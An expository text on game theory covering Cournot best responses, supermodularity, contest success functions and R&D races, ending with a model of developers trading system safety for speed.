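The firm's output x is about 0.78 if its rival produces nothing and about 0.54 if its rival produces 1. Novshek's condition doesn't imply this decrease, because for this price P′ + ZP″ equals (Z − 1)·exp(−Z), which is positive whenever total output Z exceeds 1, as it does when the firm produces 0.54 and its rival produces 1. But the cross-partial of the firm's profit is (x − 1)·exp(−Z), which is positive only if the firm produces more than 1. No firm would produce that much, because extra output beyond 1 lowers its revenue.

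Log-concavity can fail in the same harmless way. Let P = 3 − log(1 + Z), which reaches zero at an output of about 19. Novshek's condition holds everywhere, since P′ + ZP″ = −1/(1 + Z)² is negative, so best responses fall. Yet the price is not log-concave at totals below about 6.4. A firm with no costs would want to produce more at any of those totals, even if it were alone in the market, where it would produce about 7.3. None of its best responses therefore lie in that range.

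Neither condition implies the other, and best responses can still decrease when either one fails. Amir (2005), in *Ordinal versus cardinal complementarity*, made this point in general and obtained necessary and sufficient conditions by testing only the outputs that firms reach along their best responses. Ewerhart, in *Cournot Oligopoly and Concavo-Concave Demand* and later in *Cournot games with biconcave demand* (2014), instead showed that best responses do not rise if the price curve becomes concave after suitable rescalings of both price and quantity. This single condition covers both Novshek's case and log-concave demand.

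### Why costs break the symmetry

The log of a cost-free firm's profit is log x + log P(x + y), and its cross-partial is the second derivative of log P. If P is log-concave, outputs are strategic substitutes. If P is log-convex, meaning the percentage fall in price from one more unit shrinks as output grows, profit is log-supermodular and outputs are strategic complements. Every pair of firms has the same cross-partial, so the log-convex result holds for any number of firms without reversing the order on any firm's output.

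Only the first of the two results still holds when production is costly. Suppose P = 1/Z, which is log-convex, and a firm considers producing 2 units instead of 1. If its rival produces 1, revenue rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If its rival produces 9, revenue rises from 0.1 to 0.18. The proportional gain is greater in the second case, but the absolute gain falls from 0.17 to 0.08. The extra unit is therefore profitable in both cases if production is free, but only against the smaller rival if each unit costs 0.1.

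Costs are subtracted from revenue, so a firm must compare them with the absolute gain in revenue. More rival output always lowers the firm's starting revenue. With log-concave demand it also lowers the proportional gain, so the absolute gain falls. With log-convex demand it raises the proportional gain, so the absolute gain can rise or fall.

A formula shows how much cost it takes to change the sign. At an interior best response marginal revenue equals marginal cost, P + xP′ = C′, so x = −(P − C′)/P′. Putting this into the cross-partial P′ + xP″ gives

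[P′² − (P − C′)P″] / P′.

Since P′ is negative, the cross-partial has the same sign as

(P − C′)P″ − P′².

Amir gives this cost-corrected test in *Supermodularity and Complementarity in Economics* (2005), an elementary survey. Best responses fall where the expression is negative and rise where it is positive. When marginal cost is a constant c, the expression is positive exactly where the profit margin P − c is log-convex.

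The cost enters only through the term −C′P″. Every log-convex price curve is convex, so P″ is positive and a higher marginal cost lowers the expression, towards strategic substitutes. With log-concave demand, the expression is at most zero without costs, and it remains so as long as the price covers marginal cost. If P″ is positive, costs lower the expression further, and if P″ is negative, they raise it but not above zero.

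For P = exp(−Z), the same formula equals −C′·exp(−Z), so a subsidy that makes marginal cost negative makes outputs complements. Suppose a government pays 0.01 per unit and no firm can produce more than 5 units. A firm's best response then rises from 1.03 to 1.08 as its rival's output goes from 0 to 1. Amir's argument for substitutes doesn't apply here, because producing more lowers the firm's net cost.

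For power demand, P = 1/Zᵃ with a > 0, and constant unit cost c, the expression is a positive number times

P − (1 + a)c.

Outputs are complements when the price is more than (1 + a) times the unit cost, and substitutes when it is less. Benallou and colleagues point out that Novshek's condition fails at every output, but this failure doesn't determine which way best responses move.

With a = 1 and c = 0.1, a firm's best response to its rival's output y is √(10y) − y. It rises from 1.6 at y = 0.4 to 2.5 at y = 2.5, then falls back to 1.6 at y = 6.4. The firm produces nothing if y is 10 or more. Because the cross-partial of each firm's payoff changes sign, no reversal of order can make this game supermodular over the whole range.

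Two firms with these costs both produce 2.5 in equilibrium, at the peak, where a small change by one has almost no effect on the other's output. Unequal costs move the firms to opposite sides of the peak. If Firm 1's unit cost is 0.05 and Firm 2's is 0.15, total output is still 5 and the price is still 0.2, which is more than twice Firm 1's cost but less than twice Firm 2's. Firm 1, which produces 3.75, would expand if Firm 2 expanded slightly, while Firm 2, which produces 1.25, would cut back if Firm 1 expanded.

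Kamburova and Marinov prove that an equilibrium exists with any number of firms if costs are convex and strictly increasing and 1/P is convex, a weaker requirement than log-concavity of P. For example, P = 1/(1 + Z) meets this requirement, so with these costs an equilibrium exists even though best responses can rise and then fall. The proof relies on each firm's profit having a single peak, so it restricts costs more than Amir's condition does.

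### What happens when another firm enters

The direction of best responses also determines how existing firms react to a new competitor. Amir and Val Lambson studied this for identical firms in *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets* (2000). Entry raises total output and lowers the price as long as marginal cost does not fall faster than price as output rises. Output per firm falls with the number of firms if demand is log-concave, and rises if demand is log-convex and production is free.

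The first result holds because each firm's best response falls as its rivals' output rises. If every firm produced more after an entry, each would face a larger rival output and so would not want to produce more. In the second case, the entrant's output gives each existing firm a reason to expand, and each expansion gives the others a further reason.

The table gives each firm's equilibrium output, with between one and four identical firms in the market.

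| Price | Unit cost | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 − Z | 0 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |
| exp(−Z) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| exp(−Z) | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 1/(1 + Z)⁵ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1/(1 + Z)⁵ | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The last two rows use power demand, shifted so that the price stays finite when output is zero. This demand is log-convex, and without costs every entrant makes the other firms produce more. With a fifth firm there is no equilibrium below the firms' capacity, because each firm would always want to produce slightly more than the others. A unit cost of 0.1, a tenth of the highest possible price, is enough to reverse the pattern, so that entrants make the other firms produce less.

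For unshifted power demand with a positive unit cost, output per firm peaks when the number of firms is close to 1 + a. This matches the test above, because the equilibrium price is more than 1 + a times the unit cost only if there are fewer than 1 + a firms. With a = 2.5 and a unit cost of 0.1, each firm produces 0.41 when there are three firms, 0.42 when there are four, and 0.38 when there are five.

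Whether output per firm rises or falls as firms enter matters for entry policy. In their survey, Vives and Vravosinos cite a 1986 result by Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston that free entry tends to bring in too many firms when output per firm falls as more enter, because each entrant counts the sales it takes from others as its own gain. They add that this tendency may reverse if firms share some owners before they enter.

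### Why falling best responses seem typical

In his 1996 paper, Amir sets out to explain why economists widely regard falling best responses as "typical" of Cournot markets with production costs. The cost-corrected test explains much of this, because log-concave demand makes best responses fall for any costs that do not decrease with output, while log-convex demand makes them rise everywhere only if production is free or nearly so.

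Even when production is nearly free, best responses often do not rise at every output. Suppose that unit cost is constant and that the price drops to that cost at some large total output. There, P − C′ is zero and the expression equals −P′², which is negative. Best responses must therefore fall over some range of outputs, no matter how convex demand is. They can rise only where the price is well above cost, as it is when a market has few firms or one firm has much lower costs than the rest.

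Rising responses are even less common when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% cut in price raises sales by more than 1%. For power demand, this means a is below 1. With two or more identical firms, the equilibrium price is then always below (1 + a) times unit cost, so near the equilibrium each firm cuts its output when its rivals expand.

The judgement that falling responses are typical rests on the shape of demand and the role of costs, not on observations of how firms respond. The shape of demand is the weaker support, because economists often use log-convex price curves. Benallou and colleagues call constant-elasticity demand, another name for power demand, "a standard demand function". Costs are the stronger support, so a model that omits them lacks the main reason to expect substitutes.

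Amir's results also assume that each firm's cost depends only on its own output. Calciano's *Oligopolistic competition with general complementarities* (2011) drops this assumption. If firms compete for a scarce input, a rival's expansion raises the firm's marginal cost, which makes outputs stronger substitutes. If a firm learns from watching its rivals produce, their expansion lowers its marginal cost, which makes outputs weaker substitutes or even complements. In the shared market, where the cross-partial is −1, outputs become complements if each unit a rival builds cuts the firm's unit cost by more than 1. Both effects can occur in one market, in different ranges of output or with different rivals, and then Novshek's and Amir's conditions may both fail.

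## When does the shape of the win probability make race efforts complements?

In a Cournot duopoly, each firm's expansion can make the other want to cut back, and reversing one firm's order then makes the game supermodular. In a race for a single prize, the win probability replaces the price curve. This function turns all players' efforts into one player's chance of winning, and any chance one player gains comes from the others. Economists call such games contests and the function a contest success function.

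### Why reversal fails when the prize is fixed

Suppose that two developers compete for a prize worth V₁ to Developer 1 and V₂ to Developer 2. One of them always wins, and each pays for its own effort whether it wins or loses. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning, their payoffs are

V₁p₁(x, y) − C₁(x) and V₂p₂(x, y) − C₂(y).

Each cost depends on one effort only, so it drops out of the cross-partial. The two chances sum to one at every pair of efforts. Differentiating that sum by x and then by y gives

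∂²p₁/∂x∂y + ∂²p₂/∂x∂y = 0.

So wherever one developer's cross-partial is positive, the other's is negative. Reversing the order of one developer's efforts flips both signs, so they remain opposite, as in the penalty kick. Gama and Rietzke (2017) use this argument in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests* to show why two-player contests fall outside the theory.

The same thing happens when each developer can only go slow or fast. Suppose Developer 1 wins 50% of the time if both go slow, 60% if only it goes fast, 40% if only Developer 2 goes fast, and 55% if both go fast. Going fast raises Developer 1's chance of winning by 10 percentage points against a slow rival and 15 against a fast one. Developer 2 wins the rest of the time, so going fast raises its chance by 10 points against a slow rival but only 5 against a fast one.

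Switching to a log scale does not help either, because it leaves the sign of the cross-partial unchanged at an interior best response. On either scale, under these assumptions, one developer responds to a faster rival by speeding up and the other by easing off at an equilibrium where both efforts are interior and the cross-partials are nonzero.

The only exception under these assumptions is a cross-partial that is zero everywhere, so that neither developer's best effort depends on the other's. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points out that this holds for every polynomial win probability of degree two or less that treats the two players alike. Only an xy term could make the cross-partial nonzero, and it would have the same coefficient in both players' chances of winning, so the chances would not always sum to one. The mixture model in Kirkegaard's *Financial Constraints and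 Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (2024) has the same property. In that model, effort raises the chance that a player's performance comes from the better of two fixed distributions, as when a firm searches for a good subcontractor. With two players, each has one best effort whatever the other does.

### The lottery contest is a Cournot market

In a lottery contest, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, x/(x + y). One justification is that each unit of effort buys one independent attempt, and the best attempt wins. If each unit of effort costs c, the developer's payoff is

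Vx/(x + y) − cx = x·(V/Z) − cx, where Z = x + y.

This is the profit of a Cournot firm that faces the price V/Z. Gama and Rietzke use the identity to extend Amir and Lambson's results on entry to contests.

One more unit of effort gains Vy/(x + y)², and setting this equal to c gives the best response

x = √(Vy/c) − y

for any rival effort below V/c. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*, give the same formula for a unit cost of 1. With V = 100 and c = 1, the best responses to rival efforts of 9, 25, 36 and 64 are 21, 25, 24 and 16.

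The peak is where the curvature test puts it. V/Z is power demand with a = 1, for which outputs are complements when the price exceeds twice the unit cost. At the peak total effort is 50, so the price is 2. Along the best response, the price exceeds twice the unit cost exactly when the developer's effort exceeds its rival's. The cross-partial shows this directly:

V(x − y)/(x + y)³.

Two equal developers each choose an effort of 25, a quarter of the prize. With unit costs of 0.5 for Developer 1 and 1.5 for Developer 2, they choose 37.5 and 12.5, on opposite sides of the peak like the unequal Cournot firms. If a rule holds the leader to 30, the laggard raises its effort to 14.7, which offsets part of the cut. If the rule instead holds the laggard to 8, the leader lowers its effort to 32, and total effort falls by 10 although the rule directly cut only 4.5.

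Some predictions hold even though best responses rise and then fall. When identical players all choose the same effort, no player's effort exceeds its rivals' combined effort, so a symmetric equilibrium never lies where best responses rise. Gama and Rietzke use this to prove, for almost any cost function, that in a symmetric equilibrium a larger prize never lowers effort and adding a player never raises each player's effort. With two players, if someone always wins, there may be two symmetric equilibria, and the results then apply to the larger and the smaller. *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies* (Gama and Rietzke, 2019) extends the approach to Cournot markets without the usual assumptions that make outputs substitutes.

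The larger prize need not make anyone better off. In a two-player example from Gama and Rietzke, effort e costs e up to e = 1 and 3∛e − 2 beyond that, so marginal cost falls as effort rises past 1. When the prize doubles from 4 to 8, each player's equilibrium effort rises from 1 to 8. Each still wins half the time, but their payoffs fall from 1 to 0.

An equilibrium also exists in the standard lottery contest for a reason that has nothing to do with complements. Ewerhart (2017), in *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game*, shows that a single function of all the efforts reproduces every player's best response. With two developers, a common prize V and a unit cost of 1, one such function is

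Vxy − (x + y)³/3.

Its derivative with respect to x is Vy − (x + y)², which is zero at Developer 1's best response, and its derivative with respect to y is likewise zero at Developer 2's. Each developer behaves as if it were maximising this function, so a peak, such as (25, 25) when V = 100, is an equilibrium. If the developers take turns best-responding to each other, each change of effort raises the function's value, so their efforts cannot cycle.

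### Win probabilities on a log scale

In a lottery contest with any number of players, the logarithm of developer 1's chance of winning is log x₁ − log Z, where x₁ is its effort and Z is everyone's total effort. The cross-partial with respect to x₁ and any rival's effort xⱼ is 1/Z², which is positive, so the win probability is log-supermodular without reversing the order on any player's effort. The same holds if the chance of winning is φ(x₁) divided by the sum of every player's φ(xᵢ), where φ is an increasing function. The cross-partial is then φ′(x₁)φ′(xⱼ) divided by the square of that sum.

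In another common model, each developer's result is effort plus random noise, and the best result wins. Let G(t) be the chance of winning with a lead of t in effort, so Developer 1 wins with probability G(x − y). The cross-partial of log G(x − y) is −(log G)″(x − y). The win probability is therefore log-supermodular exactly when G is log-concave, meaning that each further unit of lead multiplies the chance of winning by a factor no larger than the last. G is log-concave for both normal and logistic noise. With logistic noise, G(x − y) equals eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), so the model is also an effort-share contest with φ(x) = eˣ.

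Suppose G is the standard normal distribution function. One more unit of effort raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 84%, a factor of 1.7, if its rival exerts equal effort. The chance rises from 16% to 50%, a factor of 3.2, if the rival is one unit ahead, and from 2.3% to 16%, a factor of 7, if the rival is two units ahead. The proportional gain therefore grows with the rival's effort.

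This pattern fails when luck is heavy-tailed. If G is the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with much fatter tails than the normal distribution, the same four positions give chances of 75%, 50%, 25% and 15%. One more unit multiplies the developer's chance by 1.5 against an equal rival, by 2 against a rival one unit ahead, and by 1.7 against a rival two units ahead. Log-concavity fails wherever the developer's chance is below about 37%.

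Research may well be closer to the heavy-tailed case, so normal noise is mostly a convenience in a model of a research race. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, note that the value of inventions has a heavy tail because innovation produces many failures and a few breakthroughs. They show that adding competitors can lower total effort when the tail is heavy. They also found almost no empirical work on how the shape of luck affects behaviour in tournaments.

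Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, derives a result that covers both kinds of model. Each player's effort shapes the distribution of its own performance, and the best performance wins. If the likelihood ratio between a higher and a lower effort rises with performance, so that better performance is stronger evidence of higher effort, then each player's win probability is log-supermodular for any number of players.

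A log-supermodular win probability makes efforts complements if the whole payoff is a product, p₁(x, y)·W(x), where W is the value of winning and depends only on the developer's own effort. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and W contributes nothing to the cross-partial. This requires that the loser gets nothing and that nobody pays a cost regardless of the outcome. (A fixed payment to the loser does no harm, because it only shrinks the stake.)

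A developer that pays for its effort only if it wins is in this position. With a lottery win probability, its payoff is (V − x)·x/(x + y), and Chowdhury and Sheremeta's general formula gives the best response

x = √(y² + Vy) − y.

When only the winner pays for its effort, a developer's best response rises with its rival's effort y, for every y. With V = 100, two such developers each choose 33.3 in equilibrium, compared with 25 when the loser pays too. Payoffs are also close to a product of the win probability and the value of winning in some models of patent races, and in models where moving faster raises the risk of disaster.

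If the developer pays for its effort whether or not it wins, its incentive depends on the absolute gain in its chance of winning, as with costs in a Cournot market. In the normal example, one more unit of effort raises that chance by 34 percentage points against a rival one unit ahead but by only 14 against a rival two units ahead, although the proportional gain more than doubles. A developer one unit behind may therefore reduce its effort when its rival moves further ahead.

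### Which racer speeds up and which eases off

Kirkegaard's phrase "log-supermodular contests" is easy to misread, because in these contests one of two players usually sees efforts as substitutes. The name comes mainly from a condition on the marginal return to effort, which is the rate at which extra effort raises the chance of beating a given performance level. Kirkegaard requires this return to be log-supermodular in the performance level and the effort. A player that already works hard then has a larger proportional advantage in what an extra unit achieves when the target is difficult than when it is easy. (The condition on likelihood ratios completes the definition.)

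In the model, effort reduces a player's payoff whether they win or lose. Kirkegaard proves that when two players have access to the same performance distributions, efforts are complements for the favourite and substitutes for the underdog. Avinash Dixit had shown this in 1987 for two families of win probability.

The proof makes use of the fixed-prize obstacle. Let F(z | a) be the chance that a player with effort a performs no better than z, let f be the density, and let subscript a denote a derivative with respect to effort. Developer 1's cross-partial is the integral over z of

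F_a(z | y)·f_a(z | x),

and Developer 2's is the same with x and y exchanged. If x is greater than y, the condition on marginal returns makes Developer 1's integrand larger at every z, so its cross-partial is larger too. The two cross-partials sum to zero, so Developer 1's is positive and Developer 2's is negative.

In the lottery contest, for example, the developers with unit costs of 0.5 and 1.5 choose efforts of 37.5 and 12.5. If the laggard's unit cost rises to 2, its effort falls to 8 and the leader's falls to 32. If instead the leader's unit cost falls to 0.25, its effort rises to 49 and the laggard's falls to 8.2. Kirkegaard shows that, throughout the family, when both players have access to the same technology, a weaker underdog lowers both efforts and a stronger favourite widens the gap. The effect on total effort depends on the details.

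That two rivals respond in opposite directions follows from the fixed prize. Which of them speeds up depends on the functional form. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* takes the win probability

½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy),

whose cross-partial is 2a(x − y). If a is positive, the leader sees complements, as in the lottery contest. If a is negative, the leader eases off when the laggard speeds up, and the laggard speeds up when the leader does. The paper notes that the Tullock family, which replaces each effort in the lottery formula with a power of it, rules out the negative case by construction.

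Kirkegaard gives an example of performance distributions that produce the negative case, with a = −1/90. The best response then either falls and later rises, or moves in only one direction. Kirkegaard regards such contests as rare and quotes a 2020 paper by Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels, who found that the condition on marginal returns holds for every distribution they knew to be common in economic applications. That finding reflects which distributions modellers choose, so it is weak evidence about how research races work. Kirkegaard also shows that when players have different technologies, for instance when one performs steadily and the other erratically, the favourite may not be the player for whom efforts are complements.

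### Three or more racers

With a third developer, the cross-partials of the three win probabilities with respect to x₁ and x₂ still sum to zero, but those of Developers 1 and 2 no longer have to cancel each other. Both can be negative, which makes each developer's effort a substitute for the other's, as long as Developer 3's cross-partial is positive.

In a lottery contest, the cross-partial of a developer's win probability in its own effort and any rival's has the sign of its own effort minus its rivals' total effort. Efforts are therefore complements for a developer only if its chance of winning exceeds one half, which can be true of at most one developer. In a race of three equal labs, efforts are substitutes for every lab, and order reversal can't make the game supermodular because all three are rivals of one another. Similarly, Kirkegaard finds that in log-supermodular contests, if two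 players have the same technology, their efforts are substitutes for the one less likely to win.

The mixture model gives an example that is simple enough to write out. Let the worse distribution be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the better one be that of the higher of two uniform draws. Let each developer's effort, between 0 and 1, be its chance of drawing from the better distribution. With three developers, Developer 1 wins with probability

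1/3 + x₁/6 − (x₂ + x₃)/12 + k·[x₁(x₂ + x₃) − 2x₂x₃],

where k = −1/60, and the others' chances have the same form. Every developer's gain from effort shrinks as either rival's effort grows. This is what Kirkegaard proves in general: with a common technology and three or more players, efforts in the mixture model are substitutes throughout.

The bracketed terms cancel across the three chances, so the chances sum to one for any k. If k is +1/60, every chance stays between zero and one, and each developer's chance still rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals' effort, but efforts are now complements for all three developers. The game is supermodular even with a fixed prize and costs that everybody pays. Gama and Rietzke state the obstacle for contests in general but demonstrate it only for two players, and this example shows that it need not arise with three.

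### Draws, jointly produced prizes and shared costs

With two players, the obstacle depends on assuming that someone always wins, that the prize is fixed and that each player's cost depends only on its own effort. Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam (2024), in *Submodularity and supermodularity in contest games*, make two-player contests supermodular or submodular by dropping one of these assumptions. They use the theory of such games to study whether equilibria exist, how they are ordered and which way they move.

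**Draws.** Suppose that Developer 1 wins with probability x/(x + y + d) and Developer 2 with probability y/(x + y + d). With the remaining probability, d/(x + y + d), nobody wins. Per unit of prize, the developers' cross-partials are

(x − y − d)/(x + y + d)³ and (y − x − d)/(x + y + d)³.

Both are negative whenever the gap between the efforts is smaller than d. Over any range of efforts in which the gap cannot exceed d, the game is submodular, and reversing the order on one developer's efforts makes it supermodular.

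With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, the best response is 10√(y + d) − (y + d). This is the lottery curve with y + d in place of the rival's effort, so it peaks at y + d = 25. If d is at least 25, the best response falls as y rises from zero, and no developer ever wants to choose more than 25. The gap between the two efforts then never exceeds d, so order reversal applies to the whole game.

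The table compares best responses under three sets of rules, all with a lottery-style win probability and a prize of 100.

| Rival's effort | 9 | 25 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone always wins, both pay | 21 | 25 | 24 | 16 |
| Someone always wins, only the winner pays | 22.3 | 30.9 | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Possible draw with d = 36, both pay | 22.1 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 0 |

The whole game is submodular only when the chance of a draw is large. At the threshold of d = 25, each developer chooses 21.7 in equilibrium, and the chance of a draw is 37%. Reversal can also work with a smaller d, over a narrower range of efforts. If d = 4, a developer that expects its rival to choose anything from 0 to 25 chooses between 16 and 25. A developer that expects its rival to choose between 16 and 25 chooses between 24.7 and 25. Within this last range, the gap between the two efforts is far below 4, so the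 theory applies to the efforts that sensible developers would choose. The chance of a draw is only 7%. Best responses in this range fall by about 0.07 for each extra unit of the rival's effort, so neither developer reacts much to the other.

A chance of a draw lowers effort in these examples, but it doesn't always. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, study a different class of win probabilities and find that a possible draw can raise equilibrium effort above the level in a Tullock contest, even if players receive nothing in a draw.

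Draws also allow total effort to fall as players are added, which cannot happen in a lottery contest. Gama and Rietzke give an example with d = 3, a prize of 10 and strong economies of scale in effort. Each extra unit of rivals' effort makes a player cut its own by more than one unit, so total effort in the symmetric equilibrium falls from 0.62 with one player to 0.41 with two and 0.36 with three. In other equilibria, one player exerts all the effort and the others exert none.

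**Jointly produced prizes.** If the developers' efforts change the size of the prize, one developer's gain need no longer be the other's loss. As an illustration, let the prize be KZᵝ, where K is a positive constant, and let each developer win it with a probability equal to its share of total effort Z. Developer 1's expected prize is KxZᵝ⁻¹, and its cross-partial is

K(β − 1)Zᵝ⁻³·[y + (β − 1)x].

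If β is above 1, so that the prize grows faster than total effort, this is positive for both developers at every pair of efforts, and the game is supermodular. If β is ½, so that quadrupling total effort doubles the prize, efforts are substitutes for both developers as long as neither exerts more than twice the other's effort. If β is −0.2, the prize shrinks slightly as total effort grows, perhaps because a rushed race damages the market. Efforts are then complements for both developers as long as neither developer's effort exceeds the other's by more than 20%.

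The fixed prize, β = 0, is the borderline between the last two cases. When developers are evenly matched, a small change in the assumption about the prize is therefore enough to make efforts substitutes for both or complements for both. A modeller who fixes the prize for simplicity also fixes the sign of the interaction between efforts, and this matters most in a close race.

Suppose that the developers bid for the same chips or staff, so that effort x costs Developer 1 x(1 + ky) and effort y costs Developer 2 y(1 + kx). This subtracts k from the cross-partial of each developer's payoff. In the lottery contest with a prize of 100, if neither effort is ever below 10, the prize contributes between -0.037 and 0.037 to each cross-partial. With k = 0.04, both cross-partials are negative at all allowed efforts, so reversing the order on one developer's effort makes the game supermodular. Each developer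 chooses 15.5 in equilibrium, at a unit cost of 1.62.

If a rival's effort instead lowers the developer's costs, for instance because the rival's published results spare the developer some experiments, k is negative. With k = −0.04, efforts are complements for both developers over the same range, and the game is supermodular as it stands. This value of k also lowers the cost of extra effort so much that both developers choose the maximum effort under any cap between 10 and 25.

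## Why does the sign change with how the cost of speed is paid?

In most of the contests above, a rival's effort matters to a developer only because it lowers the developer's chance of winning. In a race that stops at the first success, a faster rival also ends the race sooner, which reduces the developer's total spending if it stops spending then. This reduction is enough to turn the developers' efforts from substitutes into complements.

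### A race with a constant chance of success

Suppose that each developer buys a success rate h. While the race lasts, it succeeds within any short interval dt with probability h·dt. Let a be its rivals' combined rate, V the prize at the moment of winning, and r the interest rate. The probability that nobody has succeeded by time t is exp(−(h + a)t). The expected prize, discounted to the start, is therefore the integral over all t of

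Vh·exp(−(h + a + r)t),

which equals Vh/(h + a + r). By the same calculation, a developer that spends 1 per unit of time until somebody succeeds expects a discounted bill of 1/(h + a + r).

Economists call this an exponential race, after the distribution of the success times. It keeps the mathematics short, but Doraszelski (2003) points out that what a firm has learned from past research does not affect its current effort. No firm is ever ahead or behind, so the model cannot show whether leaders and laggards respond differently.

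### Paying at the start or along the way

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm pay for its rate at the start. If a rate of h costs c(h), the payoff is

Vh/(h + a + r) − c(h),

and the best rate satisfies

V(a + r)/(h + a + r)² = c′(h).

The left-hand side is the marginal gain from speed, and its derivative with respect to a has the sign of h − a − r. A developer therefore speeds up in response to faster rivals only if its own rate exceeds their combined rate plus the interest rate. In a symmetric equilibrium its rate cannot exceed their combined rate, so efforts are substitutes there if the interest rate is positive. The payoff has the same form as in a contest with draws, with r in place of d, and reduces to that of a lottery contest when r = 0.

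Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption. Their firms pay c(h) per unit of time, and only until somebody succeeds. The payoff becomes

U = (Vh − c(h))/(h + a + r).

Its derivative with respect to h is (V − c′(h) − U)/(h + a + r), so the best rate satisfies

c′(h) = V − U.

Winning gives the developer V but ends a race that was worth U to it, so it gains V − U by winning now. A faster rival lowers U and raises that gain. Since marginal cost rises with speed, the developer speeds up. This is true at every rival rate, so efforts are complements everywhere, including at the symmetric equilibrium.

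The table gives best responses in both races when the prize is 1, the cost is h² and there is no interest. The up-front firm's best response solves h(h + a)² = a/2, and the pay-as-you-go firm's is √(a² + a) − a.

| Rival's rate | 0.1 | 0.354 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, cost paid up front | 0.305 | 0.354 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| Best response, cost paid as the race goes on | 0.232 | 0.338 | 0.414 | 0.464 |

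The difference comes from how a faster rival affects the developer's expected cost. If the developer's own rate stays at 0.3 and the rival's rises from 0.1 to 1, the developer's chance of winning falls from 75% to 23%. A developer that pays up front still pays 0.09. For one that pays as it goes, the expected cost falls from 0.225 to 0.069, the same proportional drop as in its chance of winning. This is because the race lasts 0.77 units of time on average instead of 2.5.

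With no interest, two firms that pay up front each choose a speed of 0.354 in equilibrium, and neither reacts to a small change in the other's speed. An interest rate of 0.1 lowers the equilibrium speed to 0.351 and gives each firm's best response a slope of about −0.05. If the firms pay as they go, again with no interest, each chooses a speed of 1/3, and the slope there is +0.25.

Loury mainly studied how the number of firms affects research, as did Lee and Wilde, who reached the opposite answer. In the example, as the number of firms grows from two to three to four, each up-front firm's rate falls from 0.354 to 0.333 to 0.306, while each pay-as-you-go firm's rate rises from 0.333 to 0.4 to 0.429. In both cases the combined rate rises, so the first success comes sooner on average. Some of Loury's other conclusions do not depend on when firms pay. For example, with a given number of firms,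 each invests more than would be best for society.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the disagreement to whether firms can save money by stopping once a rival wins. In Loury's model, firms cannot limit their losses even if a rival succeeds the moment after the start, so extra rivals lower the expected reward without lowering the expected cost. Reinganum considers the pay-as-you-go form more reasonable, since firms could and would stop work when a rival beat them to a patent. Salaries and rented computing power fit the pay-as-you-go form well. A data centre that the developer could neither sell nor put to other use would be closer to Loury's form.

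### Costs that are partly sunk

Most developers probably pay in both ways. Suppose that a rate of h costs k(h) at the start and c(h) per unit of time afterwards. Differentiating the payoff as before shows that best responses rise where

(Vh − c(h))/(h + a + r)² > k′(h)

and fall where the inequality is reversed. The left-hand side is always positive in a race worth running, so with no up-front cost the response always rises. The more an extra unit of speed costs at the start, the more likely the response is to fall.

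Suppose each developer in the example pays a share φ of the cost as it goes, so that c(h) = φh² and k(h) = (1 − φ)h². With two equal developers and no interest, efforts are complements at the equilibrium for any φ above zero. With an interest rate of 0.05, φ must exceed about 0.18, and with three equal developers and no interest, it must exceed about 0.69. A modeller of a three-firm race therefore needs to know roughly what share of its spending a firm could avoid if it lost early, because efforts are complements if that share is three quarters but substitutes if it is one half.

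Lee and Wilde also include a fixed cost of taking part, which does not depend on speed. This cost does not change the slope of the best response, but it can make a firm stay out. If entry costs 0.1 in the pay-as-you-go example, the firm's best response rises to 0.45 as the rival's rate approaches about 2.0, and above that rate the firm does not enter. A developer may thus speed up in response to smaller increases in a rival's speed but stay out if the rival is very fast.

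### The pay-as-you-go race in logarithms

Taking the logarithm of the pay-as-you-go payoff gives

log(Vh − c(h)) − log(h + a + r).

Only the last term contains both the developer's rate and its rivals', so the cross-partial is 1/(h + a + r)², which is positive. The payoff is therefore log-supermodular over all rates at which it is positive, and rivals' choices do not affect this range. The result holds for any number of developers without reversing any order.

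Milgrom and Roberts use the same step to make a research race supermodular. The race appears to be the one in Reinganum's *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981), where firms choose a whole path of research over time. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008), Doraszelski attributes the changes in effort along that path to the race's fixed final date and to Reinganum's discounting of costs but not prizes. If the final date is removed and prizes are discounted too, firms keep their effort constant and the payoff takes the form above.

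The guarantees for supermodular games then apply to the example. If no rate can be below 0.1, each developer can rule out every rate except 1/3, the only equilibrium, by reasoning about what a sensible rival would do.

Taking logarithms does not make the up-front race supermodular. When the interest rate is positive, the payoff's cross-partial is negative at the symmetric equilibrium, and no change of scale alters its sign at an interior best response. Under Loury's assumption that firms pay for speed up front, they therefore slow down when rivals speed up.

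### Trading safety for speed

A race in which speed costs safety instead of money can have exactly the same algebra. Two developers choose speeds s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. Developer 1 wins with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂), and its system then works safely with probability 1 − s₁. It earns 1 if it wins and the system is safe, and nothing otherwise. Its payoff is

s₁(1 − s₁)/(s₁ + s₂),

which is the pay-as-you-go payoff with a prize of 1, a cost of h² and no interest. (It also matches the contest in which only the winner pays.) The best response is √(s₂² + s₂) − s₂, which rises at every s₂. In equilibrium both developers choose a speed of 1/3 and accept a one-in-three chance that the winning system fails.

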